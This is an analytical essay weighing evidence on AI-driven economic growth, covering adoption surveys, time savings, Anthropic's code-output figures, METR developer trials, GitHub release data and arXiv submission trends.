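1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a large share of their money on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

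Baumol's effect is the reason to doubt the second assumption. Spending may move to scarce physical inputs, to jobs too messy to automate, or to what Imas called the "relational sector" on the Dwarkesh Podcast, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues suggest why the third assumption could fail. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Sales would then depend on whether the owners of capital spend or invest their gains. The model leaves out slumps in demand, so it can't be used to test this.

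The conclusion requires all five assumptions to hold. They aren't independent, since AI that could quickly automate most work could probably automate research as well. The chance that all five hold is therefore probably higher than the product of their separate probabilities, which would be about 17% if each had a 70% chance.

The fifth assumption also seems unnecessary. Growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario without any explosion in technology, and Trammell and Korinek found that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth if machines could build more machines. Moll and Imas have a stronger case for the first two assumptions, because double-digit growth requires automation to be fast and broad and people to keep spending on what it produces.

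Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% annual growth would roughly double income in 15 years. Higher forecasts require faster eventual growth than their average rates suggest, because growth is unlikely to jump to its new rate at once. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 would require 6.1% a year over the remaining ten, instead of 4.7% a year throughout. A tenfold increase would require almost 25% a year over those ten years, instead of 16.6% throughout.

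Moll has also bet on this view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner will pay $240,000 if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. If it doesn't, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others will pay them $60,000. At these odds, betting on fast growth makes sense only for someone who thinks its chance is above 20%. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

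The extreme scenario would be just fast enough for MacAskill's side to win. But the bet only loosely tests the argument, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12% in 2032, even though Moll and Imas had called growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

### Whether people want more of what AI makes

Coyle objects that most studies of AI and growth look only at supply. They estimate how much more AI will let people produce but rarely examine what the extra output is for. In Coyle's view, growth comes from meeting new needs and solving problems that people still have, so a problem that technology has already solved no longer drives it. Printing, for example, changed Europe enormously, but it did not become the main source of growth that a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have predicted. Once books were cheap, people spent most of their additional income on other things.

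Coyle expects cognitive work's share of the economy to shrink in the same way if AI makes it equally cheap, with value moving to relationships, trust and perhaps handmade goods. This is a good reason not to project the growth of AI companies onto the whole economy. But it is a weaker reason to expect slow overall growth, which depends on how productively people and machines can supply whatever buyers want next. AI and robots might be able to supply better medicines or larger homes, but if people wanted more time with a human teacher or carer, output could grow only as fast as people could provide it. The demand objection is therefore strongest for services where people are paying partly for the human.

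### When machines take over the slow tasks

The takeoff side replies that sufficiently capable AI and robots would remove the slow tasks themselves. If σ is 0.5 and people can move freely between tasks, output can rise to at most four times its old level when machines can do half of all tasks. The limit is 16 times at three quarters, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%, and it disappears once machines can do everything. Jones agrees that growth would accelerate if machines took over the vast majority of weak links, but expects the need to automate so many of them to delay the large gains. The dispute is therefore largely over how soon machines could take over the last tasks.

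Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how this might happen in the physical economy. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots would then replace those workers in factories that could build more robots, and very small machines might eventually assemble molecular-scale structures. Forethought expects robots to become better than the best human workers at all manual tasks, although people could choose not to automate everything. It expects this industrial explosion to start later than the explosion in AI software and to proceed more slowly.

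The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that even if robots could do most manual tasks, companies would still have to build each one. They therefore look at how long it takes to build factories and how many components suppliers could provide.

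There is little evidence on either side about physical bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, but says that almost nobody has worked out how long capable AI would need to develop particular physical technologies. The only public attempt it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build, which Binder found could double in size within weeks. A design on paper shows that fast growth may be physically possible, but it leaves out most of the problems that arise when people build things.

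Wages and robot production could help show which side is right. If slow tasks continue to limit growth, the pay of electricians, cooks and care workers should keep rising relative to that of office workers, while AI services become cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending. GDP growth should stay in single digits even as AI becomes far more capable. If machines are removing the slow tasks, the number of robots should double every year or two, and manual workers' pay advantage should shrink as robots become able to do their jobs. An early rise in manual workers' pay would fit both views, because the industrial explosion Forethought describes also begins with AI directing human labour.

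GDP may be a poor way to settle the question. Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can replicate themselves, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. Real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so a product that becomes nearly free soon counts for little, however much of it people use. Direct counts of robots, factories and power plants would avoid this problem and show more clearly whether machines had begun to multiply without people building them.

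## What AI adoption curves show

An adoption curve plots the adoption share over time. Researchers count different things, such as people, firms or tasks, so their figures for the United States in late 2025 range from 12% to 78%.

### Why the figures differ

| What the figure counts, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work daily in the previous week | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 18% |
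| The same firms, weighted by how many people they employ | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI, according to executives | 78% |

The 32% figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The others come from three surveys that *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares.

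AI adoption rates for firms and for workers differ because large firms are more likely to use AI. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 210. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 70% of workers are at a firm that does. If half of the large firm's staff use it themselves, 35% of all workers are users. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

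Allen thinks differences of this kind are the main reason the surveys disagree, but they seem to explain less than that. Weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises its figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may know more about their firm than other respondents but may also feel pressure to report that it uses AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, about one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the firm uses AI.

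Measured adoption also depends heavily on the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Under the old question, measured adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It jumped to about 18% as soon as the question changed (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In manufacturing the figure more than doubled, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

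### Readings for 2026

The Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks and gets about 20,000 replies. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It rose 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks and 4.8 in the next 24, so adoption was speeding up. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many people.

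Adoption has also run slightly ahead of what firms expected. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In 2023, firms were too optimistic. They expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed.

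Even so, the Census figures are weak evidence of where adoption will level off. If every firm eventually uses AI, a logistic curve through the November and early October readings has a slope of about 0.5, the same as for hybrid corn in Georgia, and half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2028. If only half of firms ever use it, the slope is about 0.7, and adoption is already at the midpoint of its curve, where growth begins to slow. The recent acceleration makes the higher ceiling only slightly more likely.

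FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cites private data showing that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census Bureau's figure. The data appear to come from Ramp, which manages other companies' spending, and its customers are unlikely to be typical businesses.

The best series on workers comes from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which uses a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. It asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share who said yes rose from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026. But Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the same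 survey, gives a latest figure of 40.5% for August 2026. Use for any purpose, at work or at home, also fell slightly, from 61.8% to 60.8%.

Use at work may not have fallen. Each wave includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely move the result by more than two or three points. But the tracker also gives about 44% for use at work in its comparison with personal computers, and other surveys found no decline. The polling company Gallup found that 8% of workers used AI daily in mid-2025 and 13% did in February 2026, when it surveyed 23,717 employees (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record high*, 2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports 16% for August.

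A fall in one survey has misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use at large firms seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Willison found that large firms' use, as measured by the broader question, rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. Most of the executives used it themselves, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey is a single snapshot, so it can't show whether use in these countries is speeding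 up.

### AI, computers and the internet at the same age

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, both of which it depends on. The GenAI Adoption Tracker estimates that AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI took less than four years, which implies about eleven for computers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) found that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet around five. Most American homes didn't have a personal computer until 20 years after the first mass-market model went on sale in 1981.

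These comparisons fairly measure how quickly people started using each technology, but they make AI look further along than it is. Firms had to buy a computer for each new user, whereas most AI users already had one. A computer on an office desk was likely to be in use for much of the day, but someone who asks a free chatbot a question every other week can count as an AI user, so 44% adoption of AI may involve much less use than 44% adoption of computers did.

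### Use per worker

The breadth of adoption is the number of people who use AI, and its depth is how much each of them uses it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers used generative AI in May 2026, and that they used it for 6.3% of all work hours. That is about 14% of the average user's work hours, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

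AI use is also shallow when measured by task. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes a survey that asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed and which they regularly did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who performed them. Even in the occupations with the most users, different people used AI for different parts of the same job.

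The type of work explained only part of the pattern. Medical secretaries used AI much less than measures of its technical abilities predicted (17% against 61%), probably because they handle sensitive records. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, about twice the predicted share. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, which suggests that newer users should also use it for more tasks as they gain experience.

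So far, though, the average user doesn't seem to be saving more time. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate the time AI saves as a share of all work hours. Dividing this by the share of workers who use AI gives the approximate saving per user.

| Period | Workers who use generative AI at work | Time saved, all workers | Time saved per user |
|---|---|---|---|
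| Early 2025 | 32.7% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Early 2026 | 43.4% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The time saved per user stayed at about 5%, or two hours in a 40-hour week, while much better models came out. Almost all of the increase in total time saved therefore came from more people using AI. The average may understate progress among experienced users, because new users made up about a quarter of all users in early 2026 and probably saved less time. If new users saved half as much as experienced ones, the saving for experienced users would have risen from 4.9% to 5.7% over the year, which is still slow progress. These figures are users' own estimates and don't count any gain in quality.

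### Delegation, tokens and revenue

Records from AI companies suggest a faster increase in depth. Appel and colleagues at Anthropic classified conversations with the company's model Claude. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share in which users handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39%. Requests to write new code became more common, while requests to fix errors became less common. The models may have become more reliable, or users may have learned to trust them. Claude was also attracting new kinds of users, so the rise in delegation may reflect a change in who was using it.

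*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that the company sells to large organisations. The number of tokens the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew almost fourfold. If the total was 100 in June, it was 700 in March, and nearly 400 of that went to the June customers. They therefore accounted for about half of the increase of 600.

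A fourfold rise in nine months is hard to reconcile with time savings that stayed at two hours a week. The customers in OpenAI's records are unusual, since the American public companies among them are larger and spend more on research than other public companies. More of their employees may have started using ChatGPT, which would count as breadth in a survey of workers. The answers may also have used more tokens without becoming more useful, as when a ten-page report replaces a one-page summary that does the same job.

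Revenue is harder to inflate in this way because customers have to pay. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

A change in the mix of companies could explain much of this apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, then 190, then 1,270. That is growth of 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

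Anthropic's growth did speed up in the first three months of 2026, when its revenue tripled. Todd doubted that this could last, because there weren't enough chips to serve so much extra demand, and thought Anthropic's growth might eventually slow to OpenAI's rate. That would end the acceleration in total revenue even if businesses everywhere kept increasing their use of AI.

Revenue also combines breadth, depth and price. If customers use three times as many tokens and the price of a token halves, revenue rises by only 50%. Revenue understates growth in use when prices fall, and it can't show whether the money came from new customers or from existing ones who used AI more.

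### What each account predicts

If AI is a step change, breadth and depth should flatten together, because new users quickly get the tools' full benefit. If it is diffusing gradually, breadth should flatten first while depth keeps rising for years, as firms learn to reorganise their work around AI. In a takeoff, AI systems would become the main users of AI, running experiments, writing code and giving work to other models.

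Breadth is still rising in most surveys, so it is too early to tell a step change from diffusion by how the curves flatten. The evidence on depth is mixed. A constant saving of two hours a week fits a step change with a fixed gain per adopter, while the growth in tokens among OpenAI's existing customers fits diffusion better, provided the extra text is useful.

These data show little sign of the takeoff pattern, but they would probably not capture it. Surveys of workers and firms don't count requests that one AI system sends to another. In ChatGPT Enterprise, almost all the tokens up to March 2026 came from ordinary chat and similar tools rather than from agents. But those records leave out the API, which companies use to connect their own software to a model, and where many agents could be running. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use of Claude through the API was automation,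 compared with about 50% in the chat product. Automation isn't the same as use by AI systems, though, because it includes simple programs written by people, such as one that sends every incoming invoice to Claude. A better test would track how many tokens agents use on work that other agents gave them, and compare that with use by people.

Adoption curves also don't show how much each adopter gains from AI, which can keep growing after the share of users stops rising. If the Census Bureau's figure levelled off at 90% of firms and each adopting firm's output gain from AI then rose from 5% to 100%, total output would go from 4.5% to 90% above its pre-AI level while the curve stayed flat. The curve would also stay flat during a takeoff in an AI laboratory where everyone already uses AI.

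## From lines of code to useful work

The gain per adopter is easier to study in programming than in most fields, because developers' tools record every line changed, every review and every release. But a thousand lines of code may contain a better way to train a model or a web page that nobody visits, so estimating useful work from the amount of code requires several assumptions.

### Anthropic's output of code

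In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day into their shared codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so comparing with that whole period gives about the same multiple. The essay's introduction uses 2021–2025 instead, a higher baseline because output began to climb in 2025.

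Anthropic's daily output per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the updated prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). That is far above the earlier trend. Output was 2.5 times the 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If it had kept growing at the average pace of those quarters, it would have reached about 14 times the 2024 average.

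Different definitions may explain part of the jump. The essay's chart divides the code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, while the prospectus divides it by the number of engineers. If 100 engineers and 100 other employees each add 10 lines a day, output is 10 lines per contributor but 20 per engineer. The difference in definitions seems unlikely to account for the whole increase from 14 to 45.

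Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026 it polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than that.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but they may have been worth much less than four years of labour, since Anthropic had never assigned anyone to spend that long on them.

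### Kwa's calculation

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, used the 8-fold figure to estimate research uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher achieves in a given time. His simplest estimate uses the Cobb–Douglas function, with code as the fast input and all other work as the slow one. The exponent on code, β, is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with code. If the amount of code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

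This version fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. To find out how much that matters, Kwa switches to the constant-elasticity function and lets researchers divide their time in the best way. Two equations then link the research uplift U to the increase in code M:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The new quantity, g, is how many times as much code a researcher writes per hour of coding. Nobody outside the company knows g, but M is public, so for any σ we can look for the g that produces that M and then calculate U.

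If σ is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers cut their coding time from 50% to 17%. To produce 8 times as much code, they must code 23 times as fast. The hours this frees go to other work, and uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time coding. They need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount, and uplift is 2.91. A low elasticity makes extra code less valuable, but it also implies that AI has sped up coding more, and the two effects nearly cancel.

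They cancel so neatly because of the number 8. For values of σ near 1, the change in uplift is approximately

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. It is 0.08 when M is 8 and 3.4 when M is 45, so uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to the elasticity when M is 45 as when it is 8.

The table shows results for M = 45, with β kept at 0.5. These are new calculations using Kwa's formula, not Kwa's own results.

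| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 8 | Coding speedup if M = 45 | Time spent coding if M = 45 | Uplift if M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The third-quarter figure is therefore compatible with a rise in research output to anywhere from about 4 to 12 times its earlier level, even if every new line is as good as an old one. To narrow this range, Kwa suggests that the company measure how its researchers divide their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is close to 1. The choice of β matters too, even for an eightfold increase in code. With σ at 1, uplift would be 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

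### Wordy code and barely useful code

AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If we take Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, the 8-fold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and uplift falls from 2.8 to 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and output then more than tripled in two quarters. Switching from terse human code to wordy AI code inflates growth in the line count only while the switch is happening. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated as people stop having time to read it, and this seems a bigger risk at 45 times the old volume than at 8 times.

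The other problem is code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. People may write such code more than 20 times as fast as before, though it is worth perhaps 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. They may also write too much of it because working with AI is fun. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7 before any correction for wordiness.

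Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, gives these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, there is only about 2.7 times as much useful code. Uplift is then about 1.6, and the same discount lowers the third-quarter figure from 6.7 to 3.9. Kwa still considers an uplift below 2 unlikely and 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable for the second quarter, but the third-quarter figure is too sensitive to the assumptions to support a useful estimate.

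### METR's developer trials

A randomised trial can avoid these problems by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long they take. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran at METR in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks first, and the researchers then used a simulated coin toss to allow or forbid AI for each one. Wordy code couldn't inflate the result, because each task counted once however many lines it took.

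Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%. The trial used models from the first half of 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown does not show how the tools of late 2026 affect speed. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

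METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI allowed among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR (2026) considers the results only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, because it could no longer maintain a proper comparison group. More developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made recruitment harder.

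Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves eight hours on three of them and one hour on each of the others, or 31% in total. If the developer leaves the three tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

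METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning everyone the same tasks. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) doubts that any controlled experiment is practical now that everyone uses AI. He also points out that the trials studied individuals choosing their own work, whereas most commercial software comes from teams that have to coordinate.

### From code to releases

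The best evidence on finished software comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Because developers who don't use AI are scarce, the study compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

Developers save their work in small batches called commits. They then bundle these commits into a pull request, which asks colleagues to review them and add them to the project. Later, they package the project as a release for others to use. The table shows how much each count had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted two kinds of tool.

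| | Autocomplete | Interactive coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A rise of 741% means 8.4 times as much code, almost the same multiple as Anthropic's in the second quarter. But these developers published only 1.2 times as many releases. Each release may contain more improvements than before, so the number of releases probably understates the gain. Research also has different bottlenecks from published software. Even so, the gap shows that a large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in what people outside the team can use.

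The study isn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. People who took up Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. Demirer and colleagues treat that 23% as an upper limit on the bias, and it is well below the 109% increase for agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by an elasticity of about 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that each later stage requires. That is half the lowest value Kwa considers plausible for Anthropic. If we put 0.25 into Kwa's formula, 8 times as much code would require researchers to code about 270 times as fast while spending less than 2% of their time coding. The two elasticities describe different kinds of work, and Demirer and colleagues call their estimate suggestive. But if the true value at Anthropic is near 0.25, much of the new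 code must be worth less than the old.

Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in 2025, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Some of the additional apps may still have found a small audience. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them. These figures also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where AI could be more useful.

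### Reviews and defects

Inside companies, the additional code tends to get stuck at review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms up to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are smaller than in the GitHub study, probably because not everyone at an adopting firm uses the tools. The number of tasks that firms completed and put into service did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks hadn't become larger either, judging by how long a model predicted they would take.

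Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. Reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, had reported from an earlier version of the study that code quality didn't seem to suffer. Both findings can be true if reviewers catch the additional mistakes, but then the time they spend is part of the work of producing the new code.

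Other data suggest that reviewers don't catch everything. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual developers' output. Bugs per developer would double at constant quality if each developer wrote twice as much code. Incidents per pull request are better evidence of falling quality, although a pull request may also contain more code than it used to. Bowley cites a 2026 report from CircleCI, a company that runs automated software tests. The report found that teams were coding faster, but less of their code was reaching users and their systems had become less stable.

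Anthropic describes a more favourable trend in its own code. Staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, and many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by May 2026. In May, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. None of this measures defects in finished software. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too, and the company now has Claude check every proposed change. In a test on past code, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's chatbot website.

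### What each account predicts for software

The three accounts predict different combinations of volume, quality and finished products.

| | Volume of code | Defects per change | Finished products that people use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step change | Jumps, then levels off | Rise while teams adjust, then settle | Rise once, by less than volume |
| Gradual diffusion | Rises early | Rise at first, then fall as teams reorganise reviewing and testing | Keep rising for years after volume has slowed |
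| Fast takeoff | Keeps accelerating | Stay level or fall as AI takes over reviewing | Accelerate as well, first in AI research |

The volume of code is still rising fast. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits, and Anthropic's essay gives figures of about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, or 14 billion a year. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, developers who used every kind of AI tool made only 2.8 times as many commits as before. Most of the 14-fold rise must therefore come from newer tools, new users or agents that commit their work automatically. If volume kept accelerating while use and releases stayed almost flat, that would be a sign that each line was losing value rather than evidence of a takeoff.

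For ordinary software, both a step change and gradual diffusion would begin with a large rise in code volume, more defects and slightly more releases. The timing of the gains can help distinguish them. Among people who adopted Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code when it came out, the effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when a stronger model arrived in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the increase. That pattern looks like a series of steps. Under gradual diffusion, releases would also rise between new models, as teams found faster ways to review and test code.

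An AI laboratory's most important finished product is a better model. Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code would be evidence of a takeoff only if it were making the company's models improve faster and faster.

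## Papers and proofs: quantity against quality

A software company can count its customers, but most scientific papers are free and have few readers, so it is harder to tell how valuable a rise in their number is. According to Boboris, authors submitted 9,869 papers to arXiv in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew 9.6% a year for the first eight years and 40% a year for the next two. At the earlier rate, authors would have submitted about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the actual number was 63% higher.

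AI probably accounts for most of the difference, partly because researchers use it in their work and partly because more of them are writing about it. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a blog post criticising the site's new limits.

### How a cap distorts the count

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began to limit each submitter to two papers a month. Authors still submitted a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. Most authors presumably never wrote more than two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having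 members take turns submitting, because it applies to the submitter, not the co-authors.

If AI raises output much further, though, the cap could make submissions level off while authors keep writing more. Suppose 90 authors write one paper a month and ten write five. Together they write 140 papers but can submit only 110. If AI doubles everyone's output, they write 280 and submit 200. If output doubles again, they write 560 but still submit 200. The submission count would look like a step change that had ended, and only new submitters could raise it further.

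The cap may also change what authors submit. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so authors have a reason to hold back weak papers or merge two short ones. Useful output could then rise while the count stays flat. Avasthi objects that the amount of science on the server now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap, so arXiv may change it, and each change would break the series again. The number of people who submit at least one paper would be a steadier indicator, although it measures only how many people are writing.

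### What early adopters gained

The best-known estimate of the gain per adopter in science comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They then looked for the AI pattern in newer abstracts and counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed it.

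Authors who adopted AI posted more papers than similar authors who had not: 36.2% more on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv (life sciences) and 59.8% more on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The comparison excludes papers in the core areas of AI research so that the boom in that field would not affect the result. Authors with Asian names who worked in Asia gained most, up to 89.3% on bioRxiv, which suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English.

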